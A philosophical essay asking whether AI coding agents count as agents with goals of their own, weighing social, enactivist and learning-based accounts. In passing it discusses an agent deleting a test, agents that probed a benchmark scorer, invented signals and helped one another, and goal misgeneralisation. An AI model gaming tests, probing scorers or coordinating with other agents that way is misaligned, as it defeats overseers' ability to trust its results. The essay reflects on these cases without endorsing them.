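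Agre's own early program, RA, moved toy blocks that had their names written on them. This automatically connected the program's symbol for a block to the right block, so nobody had to explain how the two were connected. Agre wanted researchers to keep building systems while looking for hidden help of this kind, an approach he called a critical technical practice. When a program ran into trouble, they would ask whether the concepts they had started with were the cause. He had begun by filling a notebook with episodes from his own life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes, and found little in them that resembled the plans in AI programs.

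Suchman and Agre show that people help make a machine's outputs meaningful and choose flattering words for what it does. But some of those words are more accurate for some machines than for others. If someone swapped the photocopier's paper trays, it would still give the same instructions. A coding agent can often adapt to a comparable change, as Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires.

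### Opposite verdicts on AI

People who start from the social argument disagree about what it implies for AI. Some deny that AI systems are agents because nobody can hold them responsible. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most people who have considered the matter think machines can't be moral agents, so a human must always answer for acting on their output. Following Brandom, they argue that this also affects when a machine's output can be a reason for belief. When a colleague says that a patch is safe, others can rely on her word partly because she will have to answer for it, which a chatbot won't. The essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* adds that language models can't make amends or suffer penalties. It suggests that people easily miss this because, before language models, anything that could reason could also be held responsible.

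Others think that treating something as a member of the community can give it standing. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend relational accounts of moral status, the standing that makes something worth moral consideration for its own sake. They hold that a machine's moral status arises from the relations people have with it, so they don't begin by looking for a property such as consciousness inside it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) retells Gunkel's example of American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave their unit's robots names and battlefield promotions. Some risked their lives to protect a robot, although they knew it couldn't suffer.

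Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve practical problems. A community can confer some of them without the others. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. An AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner dies and then cause harm. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court should be able to seize its money or shut down its software, as it would arrest a ship. They don't think anyone has to settle whether such a system really has goals.

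The two sides use "answerable" differently. Those who exclude AI usually mean a capacity, such as being able to make amends, while those who confer standing mean a status that others grant. Neither meaning quite supports the claim that social practices make something an agent. If a language model is excluded because it can't make amends, then something about the model disqualifies it, and a different machine might qualify. If standing is enough, it's hard to see what standing has to do with agency, since the ship and the river have it but don't act at all.

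People have also acted without having standing. Leibo and colleagues mention that Aristotle didn't regard women or slaves as legal persons who could take part in civic life. Slaves still made plans, and some escaped. Later courts treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to assign responsibility for the slaves' actions, which would have made no sense if the slaves hadn't acted. How people treat an AI system is also easy to manipulate. Leibo and colleagues point out that how human a system seems is a design decision, and that companies have commercial reasons to make it seem more human. If being treated as an agent could make something an agent, a company could make its chatbot one by giving it a warmer voice.

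Leibo and colleagues can accept all this, because their subject is personhood. They also limit their proposal to systems that already keep a memory and adapt over time. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a choice that is harder to avoid: either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The choice arises because ordinary assertions always create commitments, and the chatbot seems the best candidate for bearing any that its own statements create.

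### Large models as social technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that we shouldn't see large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises knowledge spread across thousands of buyers and sellers.

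This is a good description of a trained network, and it explains why the network contains information about calendars it never had to follow. It applies less well to the whole coding agent, which, unlike a price, opens files, runs tests and tries something else when they fail. Being a social technology also doesn't rule out being an agent, since bureaucracies are on the list too and some philosophers count well-organised groups as agents.

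Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, also rejects the choice between treating a language model as a kind of subject and as a mere tool. Noller argues that such models become part of how people think and act, rather than just influencing them from outside. If so, what the model did may be part of a programmer's decision to install a patch. But this claim is about what makes up human agency, and leaves open whether the model is an agent too.

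### Animals, infants and lone rule-followers

The premise that every agent is answerable to norms fits animals and infants badly. A fox that finds the henhouse door shut tries the window, and a baby pulls a blanket to bring a toy within reach. Both pursue goals and change their methods when they fail, but it would be silly to blame either. Parents scold babies long before the babies can understand, and this probably helps turn them into people who can answer for what they do. But that is a causal influence on what the baby becomes, and the baby was already pursuing goals before it could answer for its actions.

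Heidegger held that animals are "captivated" by their surroundings, whereas people let norms bind them. That seems truer of a moth drawn to a lamp than of the fox. A defender of the argument could instead restrict it to persons, which is closer to what its sources claim, since Haugeland asks what a person is and Rousse writes about human agency. The restricted argument is more plausible, but it no longer contradicts the independence claim, which is about agents in general. Agre liked the word "agent" because it covers robots, insects, cats and people.

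Enactivists dispute the premise that norms need a community. They argue that a living thing has its own standard of success because it has to keep itself alive, so a bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong, whatever other bacteria do. Haugeland's supporters can answer that failing isn't the same as breaking a rule, since nobody could criticise the bacterium for it.

That answer doesn't work for a mountaineer who decides never to climb after dark, breaks her rule and is angry with herself. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom Rousse treats as Heidegger's main rival here, traces norms to the ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Rousse objects that she can't explain how gender roles, for example, shape people before they reflect. He seems right about gender roles, but his examples show only that particular identities depend on a society.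 Someone in a society without films can't be a projectionist, but she might still have rules of her own.

Censure also seems too weak to explain why a norm has authority. It explains why Haugeland's creatures conform, but a bully can also make people conform without having any authority over them. Crowell, in *Commitment*, argues that nothing truly binds us unless we can bind ourselves. He starts from other work by Haugeland, which describes a kind of commitment that is a first-person stance rather than a communal status. Rousse accepts that shared norms lose their force when people no longer find them worthwhile, so even on his account the individual has to contribute something.

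Defenders of the social view can still appeal to Wittgenstein's worry that a person alone can't tell following a rule from merely thinking that she is. But an individual often has ways to check. The mountaineer, for example, can tell whether she followed her rule because she knows what time she started down.

### A castaway and a sealed computer

Suppose a girl grows up in a village and, at fifteen, is stranded on an island, where she lives alone until she dies at seventy. She builds fish traps, cuts a notch in a tree each day and rests on every seventh. When she forgets a notch, she is annoyed with herself. It is hard to deny that she is an agent. She can still decide where to put a trap, although she can no longer marry or owe anyone an apology for being late, because those things consist in relations to other people.

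A defender could say that she still has her place in the village, as a lost sailor remains a citizen. But suppose that when she is thirty, a plague kills everyone else in the world, and she never finds out. If her agency consisted partly in currently having a place in a living community, it would end that day, even though nothing on the island had changed.

Haugeland's account offers a better reply. He points out that a creature that can censure others can also censure itself, so the castaway has brought the practice with her. This explains how she keeps up her calendar. But she now corrects herself through an ability of her own. The village gave her that ability, so the village is a causal influence.

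The defender's best option is to say that behaviour is action only if a community formed it, just as a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Some things do consist partly in their past, and the castaway example alone can't refute this view. But the view needs an argument. Suppose a woman with the same skills and habits as the castaway came into existence by a freak accident. She would build the same traps in order to catch the same fish. The view implies that she isn't acting, and there is no reason to believe this apart from the view itself.

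Suppose a company copies its coding agent, including the harness, onto a computer with no network connection. Someone loads a code repository and a thousand old bug reports, starts the program and locks the room for good. An identical copy works through the same reports in an office, where programmers review its patches. Until the first review arrives, the two copies can take the same steps. If taking part in social practices makes something an agent, the office copy might be an agent during that time while the sealed copy is not.

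A defender could reply that the sealed copy still works within a human practice, because people wrote the tests that settle what counts as a fix. That is true, but it shows only that the task is social. A person can solve a crossword alone, though crosswords are a social invention. Someone who excludes AI would say that neither copy is an agent, since nobody can penalise either of them. That view is at least consistent, but it makes no difference on this view whether a copy is sealed, because both copies lack the capacity to answer for anything.

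### What would decide the matter

Whether the coding agent is an agent in the sense that covers foxes and babies depends on how it behaves when its circumstances change. An experimenter can test that without asking who would blame it. The disagreement between the two sides of the social argument is about whether an AI system can be accountable. Haugeland's beehive example suggests a way to find out, which is to look for the unit that changes its behavior when somebody corrects it.

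Suppose the reviewer reprimands the coding agent for deleting the test, and it apologises and restores the test. The next day, a new run on another project may delete a test again, because the correction was only in the first conversation. If the harness saved a note about the correction, later runs that read the note may behave better, and the unit that learned is the model together with its memory file. If the company retrains the model, its behaviour may change in every later conversation, including those with programmers who never saw the deletion. So the thing that misbehaved and the thing that learns are often different, which supports the side that excludes AI.

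But this could change. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can't easily escape a bad reputation, because getting a new face and new friends is difficult, while an AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They describe two ways to make escape difficult for AI agents too. One gives each agent a permanent identity and makes it stake money that it loses if it does harm. The other, loosely based on Confucian ethics, registers an agent only as the holder of certain roles, such as the assistant of a particular supervisor, who shares the blame if something goes wrong. Under the second system, an agent couldn't legally operate outside its relationships, so the copy in the locked room would have no legal existence even though it would still be fixing bugs.

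They also revive an arrangement from Roman law, in which an owner gave a slave a separate fund to trade with and was liable only up to its value. An AI agent could have a similar fund to pay for any damage it caused. That would compensate the victims even if the agent took no notice of the money. To test whether the agent itself was answerable, an experimenter could vary how much it stood to lose and see whether it took more care when more was at stake. She could also check whether a correction carried over to new tasks, and whether the agent objected when other agents did what it had been corrected for. If it did all this reliably, even with no sign that anyone was watching, the case for excluding it would have to rest on something other than its conduct, such as its inability to suffer.

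## Whether an AI system's goals are its own

An AI agent might take more care when more money is at stake, yet be no worse off when it loses the money. Many critics of the claim that an AI system's goals are its own have this difference in mind. They can accept that the coding agent works towards a billing program that doesn't crash, but they deny that the repair matters to the agent the way it matters to the programmer and her customers.

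### How a living thing gets its goals

Enactivists think goals come from the way living things keep themselves in existence. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates this with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the parts of the cell, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. If this process stops, the bacterium falls apart. So sugar is good for the bacterium, and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. The bacterium has a goal of its own because it adjusts its swimming to get what it needs.

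Most human goals have little to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these goals through habits, which they think form a network that also keeps itself going. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is partly keeping up the habits that make her a philosopher. This explanation is less convincing than the one for the bacterium, because a smoker's habit keeps itself going too, and that doesn't make the next cigarette good for her. Explaining goals through habits also loosens the link between goals and life, because a machine could in principle have habits that sustain one another.

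Enactivists reject only part of the Cartesian picture. They do without inner models, and they think the bacterium can swim towards sugar without representing it. But they keep a boundary, and theirs is firmer than the one in reinforcement learning, since the cell makes its own membrane while a designer decides where a robot ends. They also accept the independence claim, at least for simple agents such as bacteria. They disagree with the boundary claim about what crosses the boundary. Sugar gives the bacterium a signal, but it also passes through the membrane and becomes part of the cell.

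### Three conditions for a language model

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a language model meets three conditions for agency. The conditions come from the 2009 account that Abel and colleagues divided into four conditions. They conclude that a language model fails two and partly fails the third. Their evidence comes from systems from 2025 or earlier, so some of it needs checking against 2026 agents.

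The first condition is individuality, which requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself. People build language models, power them and repair the machines they run on. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the network, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which can run other computations just as well.

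This part of their verdict has held up best. A harness and a memory file give a coding agent more continuity than a bare model has, but the agent doesn't make its own chips or electricity. Barandiaran and Almendros go too far when they say that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model. They themselves describe a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers, then learns from the rewritten versions. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 worked examples written by a large one. A model's activity can therefore shape that model or its successors. This still isn't upkeep, because a bacterium dies if it stops working, while a file of weights can sit unused on a disk for ten years and then run as well as before.

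The second condition, normativity, requires a system to have standards that come from its own need to keep going. A language model has no such need, and engineers chose the measure of error used to train it. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never "realize" they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look.

That evidence is weaker than it was, because a coding agent now usually changes its code after a failed test without anyone asking. Barandiaran and Almendros mention that companies now often build this kind of self-checking into models. They could reply that a failed test is only another prompt, and that people decided failed tests are bad. That is fair, but the argument would then no longer rest on the evidence about mistakes, only on the points that people set the standard and that the agent has nothing to lose.

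Someone could build an agent that does have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues imagine a self-supporting system that pays for its own servers and would stop running if it earned too little. An enactivist can answer that an unpaid bill isn't like hunger, because the system needn't want to keep running. *Questioning Computationalism* suggests that the missing concern may be easy to supply. It considers a person whose mind has been copied into a computer without her knowledge. She won't realise that the computer's temperature now matters to her, but somebody can tell her. That works because she already wants to go on living. But telling a language model that its servers are overheating will affect what it does only if training or the prompt has already given it an aim that depends on the servers.

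The third condition is that the system must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. When a nurse looks after a patient, the care serves the patient's goals but isn't the patient's action. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model is similarly passive, because a prompt starts it and it then follows a path to the next word. They say it has no internal state, and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. They think the model only partly fails this condition, because its output becomes part of its next input, so it can change the path it follows.

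Current agents come much closer to meeting this condition than the other two. One request can start a long series of actions, most of which respond to the results of the agent's own earlier actions. The agent also writes notes and reads them later. Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that a model could easily take later words into account while choosing the next one, but Claude sometimes does so when it writes rhymes. Somebody still has to send the first prompt, but a plumber's repairs are also the plumber's own actions, even when a customer's phone call prompted them.

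Barandiaran and Almendros also had doubts about performance, though their verdict doesn't depend on those doubts. They warned that an agent following a cake recipe with 98% accuracy might still put eggshells in the mixture and leave it in the fridge. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, a 50-step job will succeed only 36% of the time. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes can do much better. They also mentioned ARC-AGI-3 as a test that is easy for people and hard for language models, but it is no longer so hard for GPT-6 Astra.

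They call a language model a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful action because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. They also suggest that its lack of its own norms may be a safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms can revolt as well as accept orders. They don't rule out that a future digital system could be a genuine agent.

### Noë on disturbance

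Alva Noë goes further in *Rage against the machine* (2024), claiming that computers "don't actually do anything", not even compute. He argues that people have goals because things bother them. He compares this to always having a pebble in the shoe, where the discomfort makes people change what they are doing. Without disturbance, he argues, there would be no games, no tasks and nothing to care about.

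Noë's main example is learning the piano. Playing requires a certain posture and certain finger movements, and nobody can fully meet these requirements. He thinks pianists make music out of their struggle with them. Talking is similar, since people constantly question each other's words and so change the language as they use it. He blames Alan Turing, whose imitation game tested machines by typed conversation, for replacing this with a tidier picture. Programmers see a game as having settled rules and a settled score. But a child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë thinks a contest in which that couldn't happen wouldn't be a human game.

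According to Noë, computers have no "concerns of their own" and invent no new games or language. So when a computer plays chess, it plays a game that exists because of human concerns.

The remark about invention is the weaker half, because foxes have goals and they don't invent games either. Agents can also invent small pieces of language, as the Hugging Face attackers did with their signals. Those agents also resisted their situation by looking for a way round their impossible tasks.

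Noë could reply that the agents were obstructed but not bothered. This is the stronger half of his argument, since a river also flows round a rock without being bothered by it. But if being bothered means feeling discomfort, the argument is about consciousness, and it would exclude the bacterium unless bacteria feel things. If it means changing course when something goes wrong, coding agents can be bothered too.

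### Sense-making without a living body

Some enactivists are less sure than they used to be that language models lack a point of view. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) denies that a model has intentions or biological autonomy of its own, but holds that the model and its user make meaning together. On this view, any stance in the output belongs to the interaction, not to a subject inside the machine. This account fits a conversation in which a programmer gradually works out what she wants, but it is harder to apply to a message board where hundreds of agents talk to one another without human participants.

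Tom Froese has changed his mind more completely. From 2017 to 2025 he edited *Adaptive Behavior*, the journal that had published Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of agency (Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, *Tom Froese*). In 2023 he co-wrote *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs. He now argues, in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, that language models make sense of things in their own right.

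Enactivists call it "sense-making" when a bacterium treats sugar as good and poison as bad. They had long held that only living things could do this, and that nobody could master language without it. Froese thinks language models force them to give up one of these beliefs. Either the models are sense-makers without being alive, or mastering language doesn't require sense-making.

Froese chooses the first option for two reasons. He thinks language models have in practice overcome the problem of common sense. Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser wrote in 2024 that no AI system comes close to grasping relevance, but Froese replies that this view drew much of its support from the failures of older systems. He also thinks the second option would undermine the enactivists' account of people. If skill with language can exist without lived experience, it is harder to argue that human thinking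 is bound up with experience.

His first reason is good, but the second is doubtful. Machines and animals may reach the same result in different ways. Birhane and McGann give the example of flight in *Large Models of What?*, noting that aircraft don't use the same means as birds. Language models needn't show that people can talk without a life to talk about, just as aircraft didn't show that birds can do without flapping wings. So enactivists can take the second option without giving up their view of human beings.

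Even if Froese is right, it is unclear what would be good or bad for a language model. He describes it as having a distinctive embodiment that depends on technology, and he invites enactivists to work out which parts of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. If the need to keep oneself going is universal, a language model will be an odd example of sense-making, because it can be very good at recognizing what matters to people while having no comparable needs.

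### Where a goal came from and whose it is

A goal can be derived from people's purposes, much as ink marks get their meaning from the people who use them. A tin opener is for opening tins only because people want tins opened. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model's apparent intentions are a further step removed, because they come from texts whose meaning came from their writers. They count a third step when the model writes out its reasoning and then follows it.

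One reply is that human goals came from outside as well. Natural selection gave people hunger and fear. If a goal from outside could never become one's own, people would have hardly any goals of their own. A critic can answer that natural selection doesn't want anything, so hunger can't be somebody else's goal, whereas engineers do want working code. But suppose two parents want a pianist in the family and bring up their daughter to love the piano. At fifty, long after they have died, she still practises every evening, and the goal is now hers even though her parents chose it.

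Whose goal it is now is a separate question from where the goal came from. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this for people, saying that an autonomous agent can make outside norms its own. They also describe writers who use a language model to complete their sentences and find that the text is theirs, although they didn't write all of it. Unlike the model, in their view, the writer already has aims and can reject a sentence that doesn't serve them.

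Agents can reject things too. One agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the activity malicious, so it was applying some standard. OpenAI presumably trained that standard into it. But the pianist also judges her playing by standards she got from her parents and teachers, so training alone doesn't show that the standard isn't the agent's own.

Dretske's account of learning can be used to distinguish control that comes from a system's designer from control that is the system's own. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip switches on the heater as the room cools because an engineer wired it to do so. When a rat learns to follow a certain smell to food, the link between the smell and the rat's movement comes from the rat's own history rather than from a designer.

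This account ranks the examples very differently from the enactive one. Dretske didn't think a moth dives away from a bat for reasons of its own, because natural selection wired up the response in its ancestors. The same reasoning applies to a bacterium's inborn tendency to swim towards sugar. So the bacterium, the enactivists' model of an agent, ranks low on Dretske's account, while a network that learned by trial and error ranks high.

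In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead may even act for reasons. One could object that engineers choose the reward, but the rat didn't choose to find food rewarding either. In both cases, something else determined what counted as success, and the learner's own history shaped how it pursued that.

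### How flexibly a system pursues an aim

A third reply is that we can tell what a system's goals are from how it behaves when circumstances change. If a taxi driver finds the bridge closed and takes the tunnel, he is trying to reach the airport. In an earlier piece, quoted in Man Without Qualities' *AI as applied philosophy* (2011), Noë described intelligence as flexible, autonomous responsiveness to real situations, and said it was a matter of degree and interpretation. That is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that computers do anything, unless the denial rests entirely on the word "autonomous".

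A system's flexibility shows what goal it is pursuing, but not why. The taxi driver takes the tunnel because his passenger wants to catch a plane, and he serves that goal because he has one of his own, which is to earn his fare. A critic of AI can say that a coding agent serves its user's goal without having any of its own.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. The coding agent plausibly has a lot of goal-directedness but much less autonomy, since it pursues a repair through many obstacles but seldom decides what to repair. This profile describes it better than a yes or no answer would, but doesn't establish how much of each dimension a system needs before its goals count as its own.

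### Three cases

We can compare the enactive account and the two replies by applying each to a thermostat, a game-playing agent trained by reward, and a language-model agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

| Case | Does it keep itself going? | Did its own learning put the aim in control? | How flexibly does it pursue the aim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | No, an engineer did | Hardly at all |
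| Game-playing agent | No | Yes | Flexibly, within its game |
| Language-model agent | No | Partly, since the prompt also matters | Very flexibly |

Everyone can agree about the thermostat. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is the householder's goal.

Enactivists and followers of Dretske will disagree about the agent that learned to solve Sokoban puzzles. An enactivist will say that it makes no difference to the agent whether the boxes reach their targets, because failures in training changed its weights without harming it. On Dretske's account, the inner states that guide its pushes are still its own in a way that the thermostat's metal strip isn't.

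A variation makes it harder to treat such an agent's goal as borrowed from its designers. Suppose they want an agent that collects coins, but in every training level the coin is at the right-hand end. The agent may learn to get to the right-hand end instead. If somebody then puts a coin in the middle, the agent jumps over obstacles and runs past the coin. Nobody wanted this, so the goal can't belong to the designers. It is also hard to dismiss the behaviour as a malfunction, like a clock running fast, because the agent finds a way round whatever blocks its path, while the clock does nothing to stay ahead of the correct time. The enactivist still seems right that reaching the right-hand end does the agent no good.

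The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the obvious example of AI systems with an aim that nobody gave them, which was to learn how the scorer worked. A critic can say that this was only a sub-goal, because people had told the agents to pass a test and everything else was a means to that. On this view, the sub-goal has no significance apart from the aim people set.

This explains much of what they did, but not why some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, since failing a test can't be a means to passing it. Training may well have given them a general inclination to help, but OpenAI hadn't asked any of them to help this group.

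An experimenter could test the critic's explanation by adapting the mouse-on-ice experiment, which Kenton and colleagues used to separate goals from means. She would convince an agent that its own score and every other agent's are already fixed. If the agent then stops investigating the scorer, the investigation was a means to a better score. If it continues, its aim of investigating the scorer no longer depends on the aim that people set. She would also have to repeat the test with the agent in different personas, because a language model's apparent preferences can change with its persona, and an aim that disappears whenever the persona changes belongs at most to that persona.

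None of this would show that the agent feels anything. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, interviewed in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), said that the incident hadn't changed his view of AI consciousness. He thinks systems like these can do extraordinary things without the beginnings of an inner life, which he believes requires a nervous system with large-scale rhythmic activity. But enactivists credit a bacterium, which has no nervous system, with goals of its own, so they can't deny that an AI system has goals merely because it has no feelings. Their objection has to be that it doesn't keep itself alive. A critic who finds it absurd that a bacterium has more of a stake in sugar than an agent has in anything will ask why staying alive matters so much.
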